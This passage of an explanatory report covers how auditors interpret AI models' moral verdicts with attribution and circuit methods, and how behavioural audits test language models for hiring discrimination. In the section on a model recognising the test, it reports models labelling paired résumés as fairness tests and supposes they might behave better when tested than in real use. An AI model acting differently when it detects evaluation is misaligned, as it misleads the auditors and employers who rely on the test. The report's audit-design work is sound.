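| Crossing an empty road at a red light | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| Stealing the show at the school play | Fine | Fine | Wrong |

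"Stealing" could get the same score in the first sentence for all three models, and the score would be correct each time. An auditor can use the other three acts to distinguish the models, but only needs to read the verdicts to do so.

A more detailed score doesn't help much. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual single score with two, for how necessary and how sufficient a word is for the output, and applies them to hate-speech classifiers. But in the theft example, "stealing" could be both necessary and sufficient for "wrong" in all three models.

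### Attributions of moral verdicts are rare

Few studies apply gradients, LRP or SHAP directly to a model's moral verdicts. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) comes close. It describes a very small transformer, with 104,000 parameters, trained on data from the Moral Machine, a project that collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios it had not seen.

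To explain single decisions, they multiplied the model's attention weights by their gradients and kept the positive results. The method they adapted uses LRP relevance instead of attention weights. For a choice between three men and three criminals, "Criminal" received 0.27 of the total score, far more than anything else they reported.

That explanation also, oddly, gives some absent characters more weight than characters who were in the scenario. Male and female doctors, who were absent, scored 0.03 each, while the entry for the men who were present scored 0.01. Absent characters can have scores because the model always receives 46 entries, one for each of 23 character types on each side, even if the count is zero. If the weight were spread equally, each entry would score about 0.02. The model may have used the absence of doctors, or the scores may be noise. Goel and colleagues didn't run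 a deletion or randomization test that could distinguish between the two.

They estimated causal effects separately, from 20,000 invented scenarios. Adding a criminal to one side lowered the model's preference for saving that side by 10 percentage points, and adding a pregnant woman raised it by 12. These estimates support the high score for "Criminal". They also show the direction of the effect, which the score does not, because the method drops negative values and averages over both orders of the two sides.

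*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) trained models to predict how guilty readers would think a suspect was, and used integrated gradients to score the words in each story. Words that readers tended to highlight were more likely to get high scores. This makes the explanations plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the models made their predictions.

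Other studies explain something close to a moral verdict:

- *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) used input times gradient on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safety judgments. It added up the scores for the background and for the question, and found that one kind of training shifted the model's focus towards the question.
- *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) used SHAP to build lists of moral words from classifiers of 35,000 tweets. The classifiers label the moral values that a tweet expresses, and don't judge whether anyone acted wrongly.
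- *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) applied SHAP to a separate classifier that predicted, among other things, whether a person or a language model had written a moral argument. It explains that classifier's predictions, not the language model's verdicts.
- Stagkos Efstathiadis (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, did predict verdicts, from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The explanations came from recurring text patterns instead of attributions, and the best model got 62% of the verdicts on posts right.

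With so little direct evidence, the best guide to what lies behind a moral verdict comes from experiments on models' internal parts.

### Ten heads that looked moral

Liga and colleagues looked for attention heads, the units in a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. They studied 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts came in pairs that differed by a few words, so that one version was better than the other. The search worked as follows:

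1. Run the model on the worse version. Add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", as the next word, and subtract those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".
2. Run it again, but copy in one head's output from the better version.
3. Record how far the answer moves. This is the head's effect.
4. Repeat for every head, and divide each effect by the total for that pair to get the head's share.

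This work studies the causal effects of components inside a model and doesn't score input words. It can show that an attention head affects the verdict on theft, but not how much the word "stealing" contributes to that verdict.

The last step, converting effects to shares, matters because the model's answer changes more easily on some prompts than on others. Before that conversion, 442 of the 512 heads in one small Llama model had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones, and so would have counted as moral.

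Liga and colleagues picked the ten attention heads in each model that differed most clearly between moral pairs and neutral ones, which covered topics such as the weather in Paris or the safety of a building. Even when measured as a share of the total attribution, these heads contributed 1.3 to 2.1 times as much on moral pairs as on neutral pairs in 13 of the 14 models. Taken alone, this result could reasonably suggest that language models have a moral circuit.

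### What better controls changed

The neutral pairs had different endings from the moral ones, such as "is typically" instead of "is morally", and different answer words, such as "warm" and "cool". They also didn't judge anyone's conduct. A head that responded to any of these differences would have appeared to respond to morality.

Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs that differed in fewer ways. Five people rated 242 of them without knowing which category each belonged to, and 227 passed:

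| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
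| None (a thing or situation) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The raters scored how moral the difference in each pair was on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence averaged 0.2. Each pair appeared with the same ending and the same answer words, once with "morally" and once without.

The apparent specialisation disappeared, and the ten heads were about as important for judging bad manners as for judging cruelty. Across the models, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other four standards was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

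For example, suppose a head has a 6% share of the effect on moral pairs, 3% on pairs about the weather and 6% on pairs about etiquette. It is twice as important for morality as for the weather, but no more important for morality than for etiquette. Whether it seems specialised for morality therefore depends on the choice of control.

The heads do affect the verdict. Liga and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs for the other standards. They also tried 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two kinds of scenario by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

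Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for these heads. Liga and colleagues also tested phrases about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these phrases as on the pairs about conduct, although nobody is to blame for losing a raffle.

The result has limits. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of producing a word like "wrong", only six or seven of the 14 models were affected more by removing the heads than by removing any of the random sets. The experiments also had models complete short phrases, so they don't show how a model gives moral advice in conversation. Much larger models might also be organised differently.

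### Features that detect the word "morally"

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues used 14 such sets and found dozens of features in each that separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

Far fewer features separated moral prompts from prompts about other norms. One might conclude that most of the features encode the judgment of conduct in general. To check, Liga and colleagues swapped the last words of the prompts in one small model and measured the average activation of 91 features:

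| Prompt | Original ending | Swapped ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 (neutral phrase) | 0.096 ("morally") |

The features responded mostly to the word "morally". On the new pairs, a harvest phrase ending in "is morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did, depending on the feature set. Removing "morally" from the moral phrases reduced the features' activation to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

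An auditor reading heat-maps could make the same mistake. If every test prompt ends in "is morally", a high score for "morally" may look like a sign of moral reasoning, and the auditor couldn't detect the mistake from the maps alone. To check, the auditor would have to score the same phrases without "morally", as well as matched phrases about etiquette or prudence.

Labels for a model's parts raise a similar problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) counted neurons whose automatically written descriptions mention ethics, but warns that such a label doesn't show the neuron is responsible for the verdict. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looked for the layers behind the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. It compared average activations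 for harmful and helpful scenarios. On its own, a difference between those averages could also come from unpleasant vocabulary in the harmful scenarios.

### Evidence that moral content has some effect

Models may still be able to tell morality from manners. When Liga and colleagues asked models what each phrase was "a matter of", every model chose the raters' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts. They also removed the part of the internal state that carries this information from eight smaller models. In seven, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and the other preferences fell less or not at all.

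They also wrote 23 pairs of "twins", which differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The model judged the act more strongly when it endangered somebody else in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. This comparison comes closer to identifying a reason than any word score could, because both twins involve the same kind of harm.

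Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached more positive conclusions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed a direction in a model's internal space by averaging the model's internal states over about 200 scenarios and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. One contrasting set covered breaches of social norms, a control that many earlier studies lacked.

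The directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled as moral from the social-norm baseline for all five foundations in all seven base models. The gap was only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups still overlapped heavily. Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the internal states of 14 models while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved steadily with the amount added.

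These findings are compatible with the ten general-purpose heads, because a model can represent what kind of wrong an act is and still use shared components to reach the verdict. But adding a direction shows only that it can change an answer, and an auditor wants to know whether the model relied on it in an ordinary case. Removing information is a better test of that, and in Liga and colleagues' experiments, removing the specifically moral information had a small effect. Yu and colleagues' directions also shifted answers about political ideology. They interpret this as a known link between moral and political views, but the shift makes it harder to say that a direction represents one particular reason.

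The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they did in Goel and colleagues' small model. The researchers could tell from 45 of its neurons, with 95% accuracy, which side the model's own moral weights favoured. But removing those neurons reduced the model's agreement with the same weights only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

### The same verdict with different views of people

A model can also agree with people about whether someone acted well but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026) studied this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a story about a doctor who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. The paper uses "attribution" in its everyday sense, since the models and the human participants rated what motives they thought the doctor had.

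The table shows how the average ratings changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| | Good character | Wish to help others | Hostility towards a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
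| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and models all judged a doctor who spoke up more favorably than one who stayed silent. But people didn't think the whistleblower wanted to help others any more than the silent doctor did, and they suspected the whistleblower of more hostility. Every model judged the whistleblower to be more helpful. An auditor who compared only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

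The motive ratings don't show what caused the verdicts either. Each model produced both in the same response, and Wu and Dreher stress that an association between them doesn't show that one caused the other. But an auditor could use the ratings to design a test, such as adding a sentence saying that the doctor hated the colleague and checking whether the model's opinion of the doctor falls as much as people's does.

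### When the model reasons in writing first

Suppose a model writes that theft breaks a rule, then that a life is at stake, and finally that stealing the medicine is justified. Most of the attribution score for the verdict will probably go to the model's own earlier sentences and not to the prompt, as with a model that reasons in writing about a résumé. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan et al., 2026) describes this as a general failing of existing tools.

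Attribution graphs try to trace the influence back. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a version called CAGE. It scores each generated sentence against everything that came before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Here are made-up scores for the theft example:

| Sentence to explain | "stealing" | "dying child" | "breaks a rule" | "a life is at stake" |
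|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breaks a rule" | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| "a life is at stake" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | – |
| "justified" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row alone attributes only 10% of the verdict to the prompt. CAGE multiplies the scores along every path from the verdict back to the prompt and adds up the results. For the sentence about a life at stake, the share attributed to "stealing" is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.28. For the verdict, the share attributed to "stealing" is therefore 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.49, and the remaining 0.51 is attributed to "dying child". In general, if A is the table of scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹.

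Dropping the negative scores is a serious problem for moral verdicts, because they often depend on weighing considerations against each other. Suppose the sentence about breaking a rule counted against "justified", with a score of −0.30 instead of 0.30. CAGE would set that score to zero and rescale the others. "Stealing" would still get 31% of the credit for "justified", even if its main effect was to make that verdict less likely. CAGE's inventors acknowledge that negative scores can be useful, but found that keeping them made the explanations substantially worse.

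Tests of CAGE used five attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received roughly their fair share of the credit. CAGE did better than adding up the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces whole sentences, CAGE raised the proportion from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smallest Llama model, so more than half of the necessary sentences still got too much or too little credit. The inserted sentences may also have been easy to ignore, since the example given is "Unrelated sentence."

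CAGE also performed best in all 80 of the deletion tests reported for the mathematics problems and for the larger models on two other tasks, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. None of the tasks involved a moral verdict. It would be hard to repeat the mathematics test on a moral dilemma, because people often disagree about which facts should decide it, whereas they agree about which numbers a sum requires.

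*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to multi-turn conversations. On the TauBench benchmark, tracing each turn back through its own context raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. But a text-retrieval method that doesn't use the model's internals reached 76.5% when it traced sources in the same way. A method can therefore do well on this measure by finding where information came from, without showing that the model used it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the method of adding up paths to models that reason about images.

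### Explaining the reasoning and the verdict together

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how words in the prompt affect a model's response without using a graph. They hold the written response fixed and compute its probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen words masked. They then divide the difference in log-probability among the masked words as signed scores, so a word can count for or against the response.

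They compared it on Qwen3-8B with six other methods, including AttnLRP and FlashTrace, which is Pan and colleagues' method. The table shows how much of the response's probability remained on average as they deleted the top-ranked words, so lower is better.

| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
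| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks. AttnLRP did much worse than both newer methods on the two question-answering tasks. However, a deletion test suits both DeltaTrace and occlusion because they work by masking words.

Explaining the whole response can overstate how much a word in the prompt affected the moral verdict. If the model's reasoning mentions the medicine five times, masking "medicine" in the prompt makes all five mentions less likely. The word could then get a high score even if the model would have reached the same verdict about stealing bread. The auditor can instead explain only the final answer, but the reasoning is then held fixed, so changing the prompt may have little effect on that answer.

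Another approach is to find the most influential parts of the reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those where the model makes a plan or reverses an earlier step. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated how much each step affects the probability of later ones, without access to the model's internals. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, their scores predicted the effects of changing steps better than the alternatives did.

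If the decisive sentence were "theft harms the pharmacist", it would give a reason, which the word "stealing" highlighted in dark red does not. But a model's stated reasons may not match what shaped its answer. To test this reason, the auditor could add to the prompt that the pharmacist was about to throw the medicine away, have the model regenerate its reasoning many times, and count how often the verdict changes.

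## How do behavioral audits detect hiring discrimination, and where do they fail?

Long before language models existed, economists tested employers for discrimination by sending out job applications that differed in one detail and counting how often the answer changed. Auditors now run the same experiment on models. They also compare how often real applicants from different groups pass screening, which they can do without an experiment.

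### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who reach the next stage. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the most successful group's:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

US regulators adopted a guideline in 1978, called the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact.

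For example, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati et al., 2025) used nine language models to score about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. It counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. Llama 4 Maverick selected 66.2% of Asian candidates, its highest rate for any race, and 46.7% of Hispanic candidates. The impact ratio for Hispanic candidates was 46.7 / 66.2 = 0.71. A ratio of 0.80 would have required selecting about 53% of them.

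Each model's lowest ratio for any racial group fell between 0.64 and 0.81, and only one of the nine models reached 0.80. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own model did much better, at 0.96. Eightfold also chose the data, the prompt and the cut-off, so someone independent should repeat the comparison before an employer relies on it.

An impact ratio, like the gap between groups in the loan example, doesn't show what caused the difference. These candidates had applied for jobs in many industries. If Asian candidates more often applied for jobs that matched their experience, a model that judged only experience could also have produced a ratio of 0.71.

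The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose 60% of men and 55% of women score at least 50, while 20% of men and 10% of women score at least 80. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50, the ratio is 0.92. With a cut-off of 80, the ratio is 0.50.

Adding up different jobs can hide a disparity completely:

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
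| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Office jobs | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| All jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

This employer would pass an audit that pooled all its jobs, although its model disadvantages women applying for warehouse jobs and men applying for office jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford University research that found a hiring tool can likewise pass in aggregate while systematically screening out particular groups.

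### Paired résumés

In a paired test, the auditor writes the applications, so differences in qualifications can't explain the result. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports their callback rates as about 9.7% for résumés with White-sounding names and 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names. The impact ratio is therefore 0.67. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

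If a model keeps no memory between requests, an auditor can get its decisions on the same résumé under two different names. An employer who received both versions would notice the duplication.

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of audit on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each prompt described one candidate and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview.

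GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs, so those pairs don't show which name it favoured. In the remaining pairs, it accepted only the candidate with the White name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black name 443 times. The callback rate was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points higher for White names.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If race made no difference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly, like 1,396 coin tosses, with around 698 on each side. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

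χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves practically no doubt that the names mattered. The test treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. When Gao and colleagues allowed for this, the gap was still between 1.82 and 2.43 points with 95% confidence.

### How later models treated the same names

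None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results don't survive a correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no significant gap. Here are seven of the 14:

| Model | Race gap (points) | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
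| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (not significant) | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (not significant) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | +0.11 (not significant) |
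| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

A positive gap means a model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names. For gender, the researchers tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the only model that favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well may have caused it. They didn't test that explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the study. The results do establish that an auditor can't assume the direction of the bias. The newest model in the table, GLM-5.1, has one of the largest race gaps.

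A significant gap can also be far too small to fail the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of candidates overall, or roughly 92% of White names and 90% of Black names, for an impact ratio of 0.98. Because it rejected so few candidates, that small gap still meant it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% of candidates, or about 28% of women and 22% of men, and its ratio of 0.79 falls just below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

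The column of pairs with different answers shows individual changes that the average gaps miss. GPT-5.4-mini treated the two races almost equally on average, but it changed its answer in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. In those pairs, 871 candidates would have got an interview only with a White name and 904 only with a Black name, so the effects nearly cancel out in the average. A rejected candidate who would have got an interview under another name has still lost that interview, even if an equal number of people gained one.

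Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely word every time, which in theory makes the answers repeatable. In practice, commercial systems can still give different answers to the same request. To find out how many of the 7.4% were due to names, an auditor would have to submit each résumé twice under the same name and count how often the answer changed.

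### An audit that found no significant bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the way an auditor asks the question affects how biased a model looks. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

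They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with openly available weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. In each field, they put 40 names on 12 applications. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, for all three fields and all three formats, making 36 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two false positives at the usual 5% level, so the researchers corrected for this, and no difference remained statistically significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points.

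A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it, so the researchers also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated the two smallest, 0.10 and 0.05, as 0.08 and 0.03, but couldn't distinguish either from zero. A result of "no significant bias" here therefore means that the method would have caught a large disparity in the rankings but could have missed a small one. Few audits include this check.

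### When the model recognises the test

The obvious ranking test is to give a model four copies of one résumé under four names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models tied all four candidates every time, but they also tied every group of résumés that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties between candidates with identical qualifications are therefore little evidence of how fairly a model ranks applicants who differ, which is what an employer needs it to do.

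The models also described 89% of these groups as tests of fairness or bias when asked in a separate session what the request was for. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, although this study can't show whether that happened.

To disguise the test, the researchers varied the quality of the four résumés in each group and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models then identified only 2% of the groups as fairness tests. When the question included a list of possible answers, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for groups with no difference in race or gender, so the list had evidently suggested the answer. None of the models identified a single application as a fairness test unprompted, which is reassuring for Gao and colleagues' results, since their models also saw one candidate at a time.

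In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out equal effects. The paper's title and its conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit more than demographic bias are therefore a little too strong. But the effect is large enough to distort an audit's result. If an auditor always listed the White name first, a model influenced only by position would appear to favour White applicants.

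The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like serious discrimination. But their schedule had put the Black names on applications that already scored 0.43 points lower. The gap disappeared once they gave every application the same mix of names.

### Why both audits can be right

Although their headline findings differ, both studies found no sign that recent models penalise Black names in hiring. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models gave Black names slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points out of 5, the direction Gao and colleagues would predict. That difference was significant on its own but not after correction for 36 comparisons.

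The two studies tested different models except for Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' study. Vohra and Ravikiran collected only 120 hiring decisions per race from each model, so a gap of that size would amount to about one decision. It would be very hard to detect in their data for Qwen alone.

The choice of applications matters at least as much as the number of requests. Across all five models, Vohra and Ravikiran had 600 decisions on Black names and 600 on White names, so a gap of 0.2 points is again about one decision. Their margin of error was only about a third of a point either way. With so few decisions, the margin can be that small only if each model nearly always gave an application the same answer whatever the name. Most of the 12 applications were therefore probably clear cases. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if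 the application is borderline, and Gao and colleagues' thousands of combinations of candidates and jobs would have included many more borderline cases.

Suppose a model gives a Black name a bonus of one point out of 100 and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. If the auditor's 12 résumés score 40 or 90, no name will change a decision, and the auditor will measure a gap of zero. If the employer's real applicants mostly score between 65 and 75, the same bonus will change a good number of decisions.

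The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues gave the model a job advertisement and the role of a hiring manager, while Vohra and Ravikiran used a short instruction with no role. Rewording the instructions made no difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, but they tried only two alternatives, both in hiring. Something other than the names clearly affected the results in Gao and colleagues' study, because GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test under what was supposed to be the same prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

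Both studies also switched off the models' written reasoning where they could. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it back on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009. An employer whose system reasons before it decides therefore can't rely on an audit run with reasoning off. It would have to test its own model, prompt and settings on applications like the ones it receives, and test again when the vendor changes any of the three.

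### What a name doesn't signal

Both audits signaled race only through names. Vohra and Ravikiran call this a thin signal, since people also reveal their race or gender through dialect, photographs or direct statements. Names also suggest social class, so a difference in how two names are treated may not be entirely due to race.

Anzenberg and colleagues removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés in Eightfold's data before any model saw them, so a paired test that swapped names would have shown a gap of exactly zero for all nine models. Yet eight of the nine failed the four-fifths rule for at least one racial group. An auditor can't tell from a name swap whether the groups differed in how well they suited the jobs, the models responded to something else in the résumés that correlates with race, or both.

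Anzenberg and colleagues also recall Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". An auditor who changed only the first names on those résumés would have missed this. To catch it, the auditor would have needed to think of testing that word or get the idea from another source, such as an attribution.

Auditors can test more signals if the résumés take less work to write. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them, adding signs of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability to a neutral résumé, one at a time. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

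The language model may change more of the résumé than it should. If it adds a disability and also makes the work history sound a little weaker, the auditor will attribute the effect of both changes to the disability. Yashwant and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the qualifications first and adding the signal in a separate step. They also recommend using one company's model to write the résumés and another's to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to résumés written in its own style.

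Their example had 100 candidates, five jobs and nine versions of each résumé besides the neutral one. The nine fairness measures they computed disagreed. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every version, but two other measures, of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put qualified people first, gave borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which had no added signal. An auditor who reported only the worst of the nine measures could therefore accuse a system of bias because of ordinary noise, and a vendor who reported only the best could hide a real problem.

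### Bias in résumé summaries

Many employers use a model to summarise each résumé rather than to decide on it, and a recruiter or another model then reads the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether the applicant's name affects the summary. They generated 982,656 summaries with four models, using names from eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job.

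The facts, average length and average tone of the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name. The differences were in the fourth sentence, mostly in a small share of extreme cases and mostly with the three open models. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had the "ability to direct staff". When the same applicant had a Black man's name, Llama listed "staff management" as experience.

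To see whether such wording matters, the researchers had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. For a given pass mark, they counted how many pairs of names got different decisions on the same application. For example, if four of the eight names pass, 16 of the 28 possible pairs (57%) get different decisions. The table gives the averages for a pass mark of 6.

| What the judge read | Pairs of names with different decisions, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Same, Gemma as judge |
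|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of the summary, which gives the assessment, those differences disappeared, but individual decisions became less stable. An auditor who compared selection rates would see an improvement. Scores based on the whole summary were on average about as stable as scores based on the résumé, so the danger is mainly in systems that pass on only the assessment. But where the wording of the fourth sentence varied most, the judges' scores for the whole summary differed by at least two points in 15.2% of cases, about twice as often as with the résumé.

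Unlike Gao and colleagues, Nghiem and colleagues also ran every request twice under the same name. When changing the name produced an unusually large difference in wording, rerunning the same name did too in 72% to 88% of cases, compared with about 20% expected by chance. So for most of the unstable résumés, the model's output would have varied even without a name change. An employer can check for this by running each résumé twice and sending the ones with different results to a person, without needing to know anyone's race or gender.

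### Auditing one decision at a time

Selection rates and average gaps don't tell a rejected applicant whether the model would have accepted her if she had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, which earlier supplied the idea of changing all the suspected proxies together, tries to answer this by combining swaps with attributions. If s(x) is the applicant's score and x₀ is the same application with the protected inputs set to the favoured group, the audit computes

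Δ = s(x) − s(x₀)

The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. An attribution then divides the difference between the scores among the protected inputs to explain what went wrong.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested this on a model trained on US census data, with a high income standing in for a successful application. In 0.9% of cases, the model rejected someone it would have accepted had they been of the favoured sex, race and age group. Reviewers found 55% of these people by checking the 5% of decisions with the largest differences, compared with 6% by picking people by group.

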